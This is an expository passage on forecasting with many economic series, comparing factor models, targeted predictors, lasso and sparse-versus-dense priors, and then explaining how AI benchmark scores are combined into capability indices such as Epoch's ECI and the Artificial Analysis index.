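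The targets were the same eight that Stock and Watson used. Boivin and Ng report results only for a 12-month horizon, with forecasts covering 1971–1997. The table gives each error as a fraction of an autoregression's error, so lower is better.

| Target | All 147 | 33 screened, whole-period data | 33 screened, past data only | All 147, less weight on correlated errors | 46 nominal series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
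| Industrial production | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Personal income | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Manufacturing and trade sales | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Employment | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Consumer prices | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 1.02 |
| Consumption deflator | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 1.08 |
| Consumer prices without food and energy | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.10 |
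| Producer prices | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

The paper's best-known claim is that factors from as few as 40 pre-screened series often forecast as well as factors from all 147, or better. The 33 screened series did slightly better than the full panel on all four measures of real activity and about as well on prices, but the screen used error correlations from the whole period, including years a forecaster would not yet have seen. When Boivin and Ng recomputed the screen at each step using only past data, the 33 series still forecast personal income and employment better than the full panel but did worse on the other six targets.

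The result also depends on how many factors the analyst removes before measuring the error correlations. The figures in the table are for six factors. With three, the 33 series chosen with whole-period data had an error of 0.92 for industrial production, far worse than the full panel's 0.63, and 1.08 for personal income, worse than the autoregression. The version that used only past data did much better, with 0.65 and 0.90. In the six-factor results, the intermediate set of 71 series did worse than both the 33 and the 147 on every measure of real activity. This is puzzling because, if correlated errors were the main problem, removing half of the series with the most correlated errors should have helped at least a little.

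The evidence that adding series can swamp a useful factor is stronger. Factors from the 46 nominal series forecast all four measures of real activity better than factors from the full panel did, and reduced the error for employment from 0.92 to 0.65. Factors from the 60 real series barely improved on the autoregression for the same targets, presumably because each target's own past already contained most of the same information. In the full panel, the dominant factor reflects output and employment, so the more useful nominal factors come later and are harder to estimate well. But the nominal series did not help forecast prices, so a forecaster needs to know which group suits which target.

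Giving less weight to series with correlated errors, without dropping any, produced better forecasts than the unweighted panel for three of the four measures of real activity. Results for prices were similar. When Boivin and Ng forecast each of the 147 series in turn, this weighting beat the unweighted panel for about 65% of them. They consider weighting more attractive than dropping series because it wastes no information.

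Boivin and Ng give no standard errors for these ratios. In Stock and Watson's test, a similar ratio had a standard error of 0.27. The difference between two forecasts from factor models is less uncertain than that when they have the same target, because they share many of their mistakes, but gaps of 0.01 or 0.02 still mean very little.

### One series from each category

Alvarez, Camacho and Pérez-Quirós (2012), in *Finite sample performance of small versus large scale dynamic factor models*, went much further and kept only 13 series. They sorted 146 of the same US series into 13 categories, ranging from 25 series on employment to two on hourly earnings. They took the series from each category that had the highest average correlation with the others. This was often the overall total, such as total industrial production or the main S&P share index.

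The forecasts cover two measures of real activity and two price indexes at three horizons, for 1971–1998. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the error with 146 series and the second is the error with 13, both relative to the error of an autoregression. A statistical criterion determined the number of factors.

| Target | 1 month | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 0.87 / 0.87 | 0.66 / 0.73 | 0.52 / 0.52 |
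| Employment | 0.84 / 0.91 | 0.79 / 0.78 | 0.65 / 0.63 |
| Consumer prices | 1.02 / 0.99 | 0.94 / 0.92 | 0.87 / 0.86 |
| Producer prices | 1.14 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.95 | 0.97 / 0.88 |

The 13 series had the lower error in eight of the 12 comparisons, the 146 series had it in two, and the other two were ties. The small set's advantage was substantial only for producer prices, and most of its other wins were narrow. The large set's error was lower by 0.07 both for industrial production at six months and for employment at one month. A forecaster who used only the 13 series would have lost little accuracy and saved a lot of work, but this is a weaker conclusion than saying the other 133 series made the forecasts worse.

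The number of factors mattered more than the number of series. With one factor, the 12-month error for industrial production was 0.97 for the large set and 0.92 for the small one, compared with 0.52 for both in the table. But for consumer prices at 12 months, one factor was better, with an error of 0.75 for both sets. Alvarez and colleagues estimated the two models by different methods and used different criteria to choose the number of factors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of panel size.

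Simulations by Alvarez and colleagues help show when having too many series in one category is a problem. They created ten categories of ten series each, all driven by one factor. Each series also had an error that it shared with its category and some noise of its own. With 50 periods, a factor that changed quickly, and independent noise, the 100 series estimated the factor with a mean squared error of 0.12, against 0.20 for ten representatives. Alvarez and colleagues then gave one category 20 series and two others only five. With independent noise, the 100 series were still more accurate, at 0.15 against 0.19. The representatives were more accurate only when the noise was also very strongly correlated within each category, at 0.19 against 0.32.

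The paper's simulations are weaker evidence for small sets than they seem. In most of them, the ten "least noisy" series gave the best results, but Alvarez and colleagues had created the 100 series by adding noise to those ten. The comparison therefore shows the value of cleaner data, not of a smaller set.

They also found that the large model did much worse than the small one when the factor changed slowly, with an error of 0.38 compared with 0.18. The cause must be the way the large model estimated the factor from only 50 periods, not the extra series, because a plain average of all 100 series in this design has an error variance of about 0.11 however slowly the factor moves. In a simulation with 150 periods and a slow-moving factor, forecasts from the 100 series were slightly better than those from the representatives.

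### Evidence from Europe and from share prices

Results for other economies point in a similar direction. Caggiano, Kapetanios and Labhard (2011), in *Are more data always better for factor analysis?*, examined the choice of dataset for the euro area, its six largest economies and the United Kingdom. Alvarez and colleagues, summarising this study and Boivin and Ng's together, report that factors from pre-screened series often did as well as factors from larger sets or better, and that the preferred sets sometimes contained only a fifth of the original series.

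They also cite a 2010 paper by Bańbura and Modugno, in which one type of model forecast better with 14 series than with 46 or 101. Because the type of model stayed the same, that comparison is better evidence about the effect of panel size than their own. By contrast, the lasso forecasts of De Mol and colleagues, which used few series, did only about as well as forecasts from the whole panel.

Forecasters can also use many series without merging them into common factors. *Does a lot help a lot?* compared two strategies for predicting US stock returns. One combined the information from many predictors in a single model, which fitted past data very well but made highly volatile errors out of sample. The other combined separate forecasts and worked consistently better for the return on the overall market and for the difference in returns between small and large companies. Stock returns are very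 hard to predict, so this result shows how large models can fail when there is little signal to find. It may not apply to targets that follow a strong trend.

### Forty benchmarks in five fields

A collection of AI benchmarks can have the same structure as these economic panels, with many tests in one popular field and few in others. Suppose a tracker measures general capability with 40 benchmarks, 24 on coding and four in each of four other fields. Each score equals the model's general capability plus two errors. The first has variance 1 and is the same for every benchmark in a field, for example because developers have concentrated on that field. The second has variance 0.5 and is specific to each benchmark. All errors are independent of each other.

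The tracker could average all 40 benchmarks, pick one from each field, or average within each field first and then across the five fields.

| Method | From shared field errors | From each benchmark's own noise | Total error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of all 40 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| One benchmark per field | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| All 40, equal weight per field | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

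In the plain average, coding has 60% of the weight and each other field has 10%, so the field errors contribute $0.6^2 + 4 \times 0.1^2 = 0.40$. With equal weights per field, they contribute $5 \times 0.2^2 = 0.20$. The plain average almost eliminates the benchmarks' own noise, but the error in coding dominates the result. Using five representatives, one per field, balances the fields but leaves more of the benchmarks' noise. Using all 40 benchmarks with equal weight per field balances the fields and keeps the noise low.

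If the tracker had started with four benchmarks in every field, a plain average of those 20 would have had an error variance of 0.225. Adding 20 more coding benchmarks raises it to 0.41 if she keeps the plain average, because coding then gets more weight than the other fields. If she weights the fields equally, the same additions lower it slightly, to 0.22.

An automatic method would not necessarily produce better weights. If general capability also has variance 1 across the models, the first principal component of these 40 benchmarks gives coding 70% of the weight, and the error variance rises to 0.53. The coding benchmarks move together, so the method counts their shared error as part of the factor. The double counting of split benchmarks in Ho and colleagues' index is a related weakness.

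The figures in this example are invented, and they depend on the assumptions that every benchmark responds equally strongly to general capability, that errors are the same size in every field, and that each benchmark's field is known. In practice, a test of writing code for a physics problem could count as either coding or physics, and the choice would change the weights.

The example also assumes that errors in different fields are independent. An error common to all five fields, such as one from tuning models to well-known benchmarks, would add the same amount to all three totals.

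Which series help also depends on the target. A model's special strength in coding adds error to a measure of general capability, but a forecast of how much programming work AI will do needs to capture it. The 24 coding benchmarks are the most useful in the set for that forecast.

The ranking of the methods also depends on the size of the shared errors. With the same noise variance of 0.5 per benchmark, five representatives are more accurate than the plain average of 40 benchmarks only if the variance of each field's shared error is above about 0.44. If that variance were 0.05, the plain average would have an error variance of 0.03 and the representatives 0.11. Anyone tracking progress therefore needs to know how much of the disagreement between benchmarks comes from differences between fields and how much from noise in single tests.

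## Can the data show which few series to keep?

A forecaster who wants a short list of indicators can use past data to choose it. Boivin and Ng's screen did not use the target, so it would have kept the same series for forecasting employment as for consumer prices. A forecaster can instead keep the series that have best predicted her target. This has improved some forecasts, but the list changes from month to month, and economists disagree about whether the data can identify a short list at all.

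### Targeted predictors

In *Forecasting economic time series using targeted predictors*, Bai and Ng (2008) select series by their link to the variable being forecast, then extract common factors from only those series. They compare two ways of selecting the series.

The simpler way tests each series separately. The forecaster regresses the target on its own past values and one candidate series, and keeps the candidate if its t-statistic (the estimated weight divided by its standard error) is further from zero than a chosen cut-off. This ignores overlap between candidates, so ten near-copies of a good predictor will all pass. With a cut-off of 1.65, about 10% of unrelated series will also pass by chance, or about 13 in a panel of 132 unrelated series.

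The other way is to rank the series jointly with least angle regression. This procedure starts with the series most correlated with the target and gradually raises its weight until another series is equally correlated with the part of the target still unexplained. It then raises both weights until a third series is as correlated with the unexplained part as the first two, and so on. A near-copy of a chosen series usually ranks late because it explains little that the chosen series doesn't. Bai and Ng used a version based on the elastic net, which adds the lasso and ridge penalties, and extracted factors from the top 30 series.

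Bai and Ng tested both methods on 132 monthly US series from 1960 to 2003. From 1970 on, they repeated the selection every month, using only data from earlier months. The table again gives squared errors as a fraction of an autoregression's. In the last two columns, the selected series enter the forecasting equation directly, without factors. A statistical criterion sets the length of the "short list", which averaged about 13 series for forecasts of inflation 12 months ahead. The figures come from their May 2006 draft, and the published ones may differ.

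| Target and horizon | Factors, all 132 | Factors, series that pass the test | Factors, top 30 | Top five directly | Short list directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, 1 month | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Inflation, 6 months | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Inflation, 12 months | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Inflation, 24 months | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
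| Personal income, 12 months | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Retail sales, 12 months | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Industrial production, 12 months | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Employment, 12 months | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

Factors from the top 30 series beat factors from the full panel of 132 in seven of the eight rows, usually by a modest amount. The separate tests helped less. For inflation at six months and beyond, they kept 76 to 81 series on average, and the forecasts were worse than those from the full panel. Using a few selected series directly worked well for personal income and retail sales but badly for inflation at 24 months and for industrial production. For those last two targets, selecting 30 series and averaging out their noise worked better than relying on a few.

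These gains depend on the settings and the period. When Bai and Ng gave the ridge penalty more weight, the 12-month error for inflation with the top 30 series rose to about 0.62, no better than with the full panel. In forecasts for the 1990s, the top 30 series still helped with inflation, but their error was 1.42 times that of the autoregression for industrial production and 1.15 times for employment, compared with 1.06 and 0.95 for the full panel. The good averages for industrial production and employment come mostly from the 1970s, so the method's record up to 1990 was a poor guide to how well it would forecast them in the next decade.

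### Why the list keeps changing

Bai and Ng also counted how often each series made the short list. For inflation at the 12-month horizon, 123 of the 132 series were on it in no more than a fifth of the months, and none was on it in more than 80%. Some of this turnover may reflect real changes in the economy, and Bai and Ng see the freedom to change series as an advantage. The useful predictors also depend on the horizon. In the separate tests, interest rates did best at one month, while the money supply, housing and employment did best at 12.

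However, the list of series lasso selects would be unstable even if nothing in the economy changed. Suppose two indicators are exact copies and should have a combined weight of 0.4. Ridge's squared penalty is 0.16 if one copy gets all the weight and 0.08 if the two share it evenly, so ridge splits the weight. Lasso's penalty is 0.4 either way. When the indicators are near-copies, small chance differences in the sample determine which one gets the weight, and lasso often drops the other.

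Such accidents are common in short samples. For example, two indicators might have a correlation of 0.95 with each other and true correlations of 0.50 and 0.48 with the target. If the observations are independent and normally distributed, the weaker indicator will show the higher correlation with the target in about 31% of samples with 45 observations, 21% of samples with 120, and 6% of samples with 480.

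Choosing the wrong series makes little difference, because it explains 23% of the target's variance instead of 25%. If lasso keeps one mathematics benchmark and drops a nearly identical one, this is almost no evidence that the first is a better guide to AI progress. The choice starts to matter if the two later diverge, for example because the chosen benchmark saturates.

### Six datasets and one exception

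Lasso cannot settle whether a short list is the right kind of model, because a strong enough penalty produces a short list whatever the truth is. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, built a model in which the data could favour either a sparse or a dense answer. Each predictor's weight $\beta_i$ has the prior

$$\beta_i \sim \begin{cases} N(0,\sigma^2\gamma^2) & \text{with probability } q,\\ 0 & \text{with probability } 1-q.\end{cases}$$

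Here $q$ is the probability of including a predictor, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the target, and $\gamma^2$ controls how large the included weights tend to be. A small $\gamma^2$ means strong shrinkage. A model without shrinkage can avoid overfitting only by dropping predictors, so it tends to look sparse even when many predictors matter. Giannone and colleagues avoid this false sparsity by estimating $q$ and $\gamma^2$ separately.

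They start with no preference between values of $q$ from 0 to 1, or between values of the share of the target's variance that the predictors explain. With standardised predictors, that share is

$$R^2 = \frac{qk\gamma^2}{qk\gamma^2+1},$$

where $k$ is the number of candidates. With 130 candidates and a share of one half, the model could include all 130 with weights of a typical size of 0.09 (measured against the standard deviation of the noise), or 13 of them with weights of about 0.28. The data then determine which description fits better.

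The researchers applied the model to six well-known datasets.

| Dataset | Target | Candidates | Observations | What the data favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro 1 | Monthly growth of US industrial production | 130 | 659 | About 30 predictors, but unclear which |
| Macro 2 | Economic growth across countries, 1960–1985 | 60 | 90 | All predictors |
| Finance 1 | Return on US shares above Treasury bills | 16 | 68 | Almost no information about $q$ |
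| Finance 2 | Monthly returns of individual US shares | 144 | about 1.4 million | An intermediate number, but unclear which |
| Micro 1 | Murder rates in US states | 284 | 576 | Very few predictors |
| Micro 2 | US court rulings on government takings of property | 138 | 312 | All predictors |

The exception is Micro 1, the crime data. One predictor, the square of income, appeared in 65% of the sampled models, another appeared in about 10%, and the rest appeared much more rarely. In the other five datasets, the method never systematically excluded any predictor. Macro 1 is the most relevant to forecasters because it uses an updated version of Stock and Watson's panel. Its best-fitting value of $q$ was about 0.23, which suggests using 30 series. Many different lists of about that length fitted almost equally well, so the data showed roughly how many series to use but not which ones.

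*Economic Predictions with Big Data* (2018), a Liberty Street Economics summary of an earlier version of the work, reports clearer patterns of exclusion in all six datasets when the researchers forced $q$ to be very small. An analyst who assumes from the start that only a few indicators matter will tend to find a few that seem important.

Giannone and colleagues also tested forecasts on data not used to fit the models. They averaged the forecasts of all the models, weighting each model by its probability given the data, and compared this with averages of only the models with at most five or ten predictors. Limiting model size generally made the forecasts worse, except in the crime data, though it made little difference in Finance 1. Relying on the single most probable small model was usually worse still. Lasso and several other selection methods beat the full average in only a few cases,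 and only slightly.

The full average had a squared error 25% higher than that of the best single model for industrial production, and 45% higher for the court rulings. But the researchers could identify those models only with hindsight, and some of the gap is luck, since the best of many models on a given test will have benefited from chance.

In simulations with 100 candidates and 200 observations, the method usually recovered the true share of useful predictors, but it found too few when the predictors explained only 5% of the variance. It can also find too many when a few useful predictors are highly correlated with a large group of useless ones. If the useless ones are not very correlated with each other, a combination of them can closely match the useful ones.

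### Disputes about the prior and the coding

Fava and Lopes (2020) argue in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity* that the model itself favours dense answers. Under a bell-shaped prior, many of the included weights are close to zero. Including a predictor with a tiny weight fits the data about as well as leaving it out, so the method can assign a high inclusion probability to a series that contributes almost nothing to the prediction.

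Fava and Lopes reran the model on five of the six datasets after adding two columns of random numbers to each. In the crime data, the model included the random columns only 2% and 4% of the time. In Macro 2 it included them 56% and 55% of the time, and in Finance 1 71% and 48%. Fava and Lopes drew only one pair of columns per dataset, so the exact figures mean little. But the prior gives every predictor a 50% chance of inclusion, so a result near 50% suggests that the data added little information. The "all predictors" verdict for Macro 2 is therefore weaker than it looks. In Macro 1, the model included the random columns 12% and 21% of the time, not far below the 23% share that fits that dataset best.

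Fava and Lopes then replaced the bell-shaped prior with a fatter-tailed one, which gives large weights more probability. With the fattest tails they tried, only seven of the 130 predictors of industrial production had an inclusion probability above 50%. For the court rulings, the number fell from 106 of 138 to 30. *Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs* (2022) changes a different part of the prior and lets groups of coefficients have different inclusion probabilities.

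This criticism casts more doubt on the inclusion probabilities than on the forecasting results. Fava and Lopes did not show that short lists predict better, and they agree with Giannone and colleagues that nobody should assume sparsity without statistical evidence.

Whether a model is sparse also depends on how the analyst records the data. Suppose a target depends on the average of two coding scores. The model needs two predictors if the analyst enters the scores themselves, but only one if the analyst enters their average and the gap between them. Least squares gives the same forecast either way, but lasso may not. Similarly, a model that uses only the first principal component of a panel is sparse in components but dense in the original series.

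Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard (2023), in *The Fragility of Sparsity*, measured how much such choices matter. They studied estimates of one variable's effect on another when researchers use lasso or a similar method to choose the control variables. In a study of Black workers' move into semi-skilled jobs after the Second World War, the estimated effect ranged from 0.24 to 0.66 depending on which state and year served as the baseline. The original estimate was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.17.

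Another example from Kolesár and colleagues uses the same crime data as Micro 1, the only case where Giannone and colleagues found sparsity. Changing the point around which the control variables were centred moved the estimated effect of abortion rates on murder from −0.34 to 0.13. Kolesár and colleagues also developed two tests of whether a sparse description is adequate, and these tended to reject it in all three of their applications, including this one. The two teams studied different questions, but the sparsity found in Micro 1 now looks doubtful.

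Kolesár and colleagues recommend ordinary least squares unless there are nearly as many predictors as observations, or more. This advice is little help to a forecaster with more series than months. Even in the crime data, with 294 control variables and 576 observations, the least-squares estimate for murder had a standard error of 2.8, too large to be useful.

### Five hundred predictors of Thai inflation

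Taveeapiradeecharoen and Aunsri (2025), in *Forecasting in small open emerging economies*, compare ways to forecast Thai inflation with about 500 monthly predictors, including commodity prices, exchange rates and Google searches for terms such as "egg price". The data begin only in the late 1990s. The table gives the square root of the average squared error.

| Method | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
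|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression, no other predictors | 2.03 | 2.15 | 2.28 | 2.65 |
| Horseshoe shrinkage, all predictors | 1.80 | 2.08 | 2.31 | 2.07 |
| Regression on factors | 1.83 | 2.00 | 2.19 | 2.45 |
| Factor VAR | 0.71 | 1.35 | 1.83 | 2.61 |
| Dynamic factor model | 2.26 | 2.21 | 2.26 | 2.33 |
| Regression trees | 3.75 | 3.97 | 3.44 | 3.81 |

The horseshoe is a prior that pulls most weights almost to zero but leaves a few large ones nearly unchanged. The factor VAR models inflation and the factors together and forecasts several months ahead by repeating one-month steps. The factor VAR had the lowest error for forecasts up to six months ahead, and the horseshoe had the lowest at 12 months ahead, 22% below the autoregression's.

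The factor VAR's error at one month is hard to believe. A one-month forecast doesn't require repeated steps, so the VAR's equation for inflation is almost the same as the regression on factors, yet its error is less than half as large. A difference in the timing of the data or in the set-up seems more likely than a real advantage, which also casts doubt on the results for three and six months. Taveeapiradeecharoen and Aunsri also used the latest revised data because the original releases were not available.

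The 12-month result is more plausible, and it supports keeping all the predictors with strong shrinkage. But the study did not test a short list chosen by experts. The regression trees, which can fit complicated nonlinear relationships, did worse than the autoregression at every horizon, probably because the record was too short for them.

### Equal weights

If the data can't reliably show which series matter, a forecaster can avoid estimating weights. The psychologist Robyn Dawes made the best-known case for this in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). He argued that a sum of standardised predictors, each given the sign that common sense suggests, often predicts new cases about as well as a regression with estimated weights. His examples included students' grades and psychiatric diagnoses but no economic series.

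Using equal weights avoids the error of estimating weights but introduces a fixed error from using the wrong ones. That fixed error can be small when the predictors are correlated. Suppose there are ten standardised indicators, each pair with a correlation of 0.5, and the best forecast weights five of them equally, ignores the rest, and explains half of the target's variance. An average of all ten has a correlation of 0.96 with that forecast and explains 46% of the variance.

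The next table gives the expected squared error as a share of the target's variance. The calculation uses the formula for estimation error from the discussion of ordinary regression and assumes that the forecaster estimates one slope for each average.

| Method | 45 observations | 480 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares on all ten | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Plain average of all ten | 0.55 | 0.54 |
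| Plain average of the right five | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Least squares matches the accuracy of the plain average of all ten series at about 120 observations, or ten years of monthly data. With 45 observations, knowing the right five series would lower the error from 0.55 to 0.51, while estimating the weights by least squares would raise it to 0.65. Shrinkage would make that increase smaller, but it could not reliably identify the five series from so few observations.

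The result depends on the correlation between the indicators. If the ten were uncorrelated, the plain average would explain only 25% of the variance, and its error with 45 observations would be 0.77, larger than that of least squares. AI benchmarks are closer to the favourable case, with a median rank correlation of 0.73 in Epoch AI's data. A set that mixes benchmarks with spending and adoption may be less correlated, and some of its series may need their signs reversed, such as the price of running a model of a given capability, which falls as AI improves.

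## How are many AI benchmarks combined into one index?

A plain average makes sense only if every model has a score on every benchmark, and most AI models have scores on only a few. Ho and colleagues had only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores for their 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Developers have little reason to run new models on benchmarks that older ones have mastered, and few people run old models on new benchmarks. If an analyst averaged the available scores, a weak model tested only on easy benchmarks could rank above a strong one tested only on hard benchmarks.

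The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) handles missing scores by estimating how hard each benchmark is. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index avoids them by running every model on the same short list of tests.

### Capability, difficulty and slope

The ECI adapts item response theory, a statistical model from educational testing that places test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. Examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams. Ho and colleagues put AI models in the place of students and whole benchmarks in the place of questions:

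$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope determines how fast the score changes around that point.

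Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale, but different slopes.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

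ARC-AGI separates models near 145 sharply but soon saturates. WeirdML separates them less clearly, over a wider range.

The formula is a one-factor model in disguise. Rearranging it gives

$$\ln\frac{\text{score}}{1-\text{score}} = \alpha_b C_m - \alpha_b D_b,$$

so capability is the factor and the slope is the benchmark's loading. Whether one factor is enough is a separate question.

### Fitting and anchoring the scale

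Ho and colleagues start with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A least-squares program then adjusts all of them together to minimise the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, plus a ridge penalty with a strength of 0.1. Without a penalty, the estimated capability of a model with perfect scores on all its tests would be infinite. The fit does not use release dates or training compute, so the upward trend in capability over time is not built in.

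The scores alone don't determine the scale, because adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving one benchmark, an old test of common-sense reasoning called WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. That leaves 253 values to estimate, with about five scores per value. Using other benchmarks to set the scale changed the results very little.

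The published ECI instead sets its scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In the paper's units, GPT-5 is 0.68 or 0.84 above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, depending on the version of Sonnet. The paper's rate of 0.55 units a year is therefore roughly 13 to 16 ECI points a year. Epoch AI gives a rate of 14 points a year for the best models since September 2024.

Epoch AI has since replaced least squares with a Bayesian fit of the same equation, which produces a range of plausible scores for each model. For OpenAI's o1, the 90% range is 140.9 to 143.7. That width of 2.8 points equals a little over two months of progress at 14 points a year. The two anchor models have no uncertainty because their scores are fixed, and every other model's range is relative to them.

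The data have also grown, to 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch AI adjusts some scores before the fit. Guessing earns 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, so a score of 25% becomes 0. In the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 43% of the problems in the lower tiers had errors. If the highest score a model could earn on those tiers is 57%, a raw score of 40% becomes about 70%.

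### Comparing two models through a third

Suppose that model A took only an old test and model C took only a new one, but model B took both.

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | not tested |
| B | 80% | 20% |
| C | not tested | 60% |

To keep the arithmetic simple, let both tests have a slope of 1 and let the old test have a difficulty of 0.

1. On the old test, A's capability is $\ln(0.3/0.7) = -0.85$ and B's is $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$.
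2. B's 20% on the new test puts B 1.39 below that test's difficulty, which must therefore be 2.77.
3. C's 60% on the new test puts C 0.41 above its difficulty, at 3.18.

C is about 4.0 ahead of A. The formula predicts that C would score 96% on the old test and that A would score 3% on the new one, so neither test alone could have measured the gap well. GPT-5 mini is a real link of this kind. Epoch AI lists its scores as 78% on a mock version of a US mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath.

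Any error in the link carries over into the comparison. If B had scored 85% on the old test, the new test and C would both move up by 0.35, along with every other model whose position depends on that link. Using more linking models would average out such errors if the errors were independent.

One linking model also isn't enough to determine the new test's slope. If that slope were 2 instead of 1, the gap between A and C would shrink to 3.1. A second linking model would help determine the slope. If it scored 90% on the old test, a slope of 1 would predict a score of 36% on the new one, and a slope of 2 would predict 56%.

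### How much each benchmark counts

The ECI's formula determines how much weight each benchmark gets, and nobody sets the weights directly. A score has the most influence on a model's estimated capability where the benchmark's curve is steep. In the least-squares version, a benchmark on which a model scores 50% has about 28 times as much influence as one with the same slope on which it scores 95%. In the Bayesian version, scores near 0% and 100% are assumed to be less noisy, which reduces the ratio to around four or five. Benchmarks with steeper slopes also have more influence. For a model with an ECI score near 145, ARC-AGI has about seven times the influence of WeirdML if the two are equally noisy.

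Saturated benchmarks gradually lose influence on the index without anyone removing them. But the estimate for the best model at any given time may then depend mostly on a few hard tests.

The number of questions in a benchmark has no direct effect on its weight. MMLU, a general knowledge test with about 16,000 questions, enters the fit as one score per model, just as a test with 50 questions does. Splitting a benchmark in two therefore doubles its influence, because the sum of squared errors then contains two terms for it instead of one. Something similar happens in the ECI, where the lower tiers of FrontierMath and its hardest tier count as separate benchmarks, as do the first two versions of ARC-AGI. The benchmarks in each pair differ in difficulty, so they are not exact duplicates, but a model that is unusually good at either kind of problem still benefits twice.

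The Bayesian version estimates how noisy each benchmark is and gives noisier ones less weight. It still double-counts related benchmarks, because it treats their errors as independent. Ho and colleagues would prefer to use results on individual questions, but many benchmarks publish only averages.

### Hard new tests and unlike conditions

A new benchmark on which every model does badly is hard to place on the scale. Suppose two models with capabilities of 2.0 and 2.5 score 2% and 4% on it. Solving the formula for the benchmark's slope and difficulty gives a difficulty of 4.7. If the better model had scored 6% instead, the estimated difficulty would be 3.7. A difference of two percentage points in one score therefore changes the estimate by almost two years of progress at the paper's rate.

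In this example, the difficulty estimate could be too high or too low, but Ho and colleagues expect estimates for the newest benchmarks to be too high, because nearly all their results lie on the flat part of the curve. Refitting the index after stronger models take a test corrects the estimate of its difficulty. Epoch AI warns users that this correction can also change the scores of models whose own results have not changed.

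The scores also come from tests run under different conditions. Epoch AI runs 13 of the 59 benchmarks itself, takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards, and relies on developers' own reports for the other 14. Outside testers may give different models different software tools or instructions, and developers can choose which results to publish. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a 10-point gap like the one between Anthropic's and Epoch AI's results on GPQA Diamond would equal 0.42 units, or about nine months of progress, if the model had no other scores.

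If a model has results from several settings, such as different amounts of thinking time, Epoch AI keeps the highest in order to measure the most the model can do. This rule favours models that people have tested often. If three settings are equally good and each result has an independent error of about 3 points, the highest result will be 2.5 points too high on average.

Ho and colleagues tested whether developers' attention to certain benchmarks inflates the index. They compared nine recent benchmarks on which at least one major developer had reported results with ten on which none had. Capabilities estimated from the first group were 0.12 units higher on average, about a fifth of a year's progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large, so this one may be due to chance. But with so few benchmarks, the test could easily miss a moderate effect. Epoch AI says there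 is some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, tune them to benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do, so the index may understate how far those models trail the rest.

### A short basket with set weights

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs each model on a fixed set of tests under the same conditions and publishes a weighted average of the scores. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the index, which has nine tests in four categories, each weighted 25%.

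| Category | Tests and weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase, long office projects (15%); AutomationBench-AA, tasks in business software (5%); GDP.pdf, questions about long documents (5%) |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0, changes to open-source software (15%); Terminal-Bench 4.0, work through a command line (10%) |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science, scientific work through a command line (15%); CritPt v2, hard research problems (10%) |
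| General | AA-Omniscience, factual accuracy (10%) and avoiding false answers (5%); HLE-Diamond, very hard questions (10%) |

Readers can easily see how much each result affects the index. For example, a gain of 10 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 adds one point. The company doesn't have to fill in missing scores or estimate how difficult each benchmark is, but it has to pay for every test run, and a model that nobody has run on the current set of benchmarks has no index score.

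How much a test affects an index depends on its assigned weight, how much models' scores on it differ, and how those scores are scaled. A test with a 15% weight does little to separate models that score about the same on it. AA-Briefcase compares models' work to produce a rating similar to a chess rating, which Artificial Analysis converts to a score between 0 and 1 by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. At a 15% weight, a lead of 100 rating points is then worth 0.75 index points. If the company divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead would be worth twice as much. Epoch AI leaves out benchmarks that use such ratings because its formula needs scores between 0 and 1.

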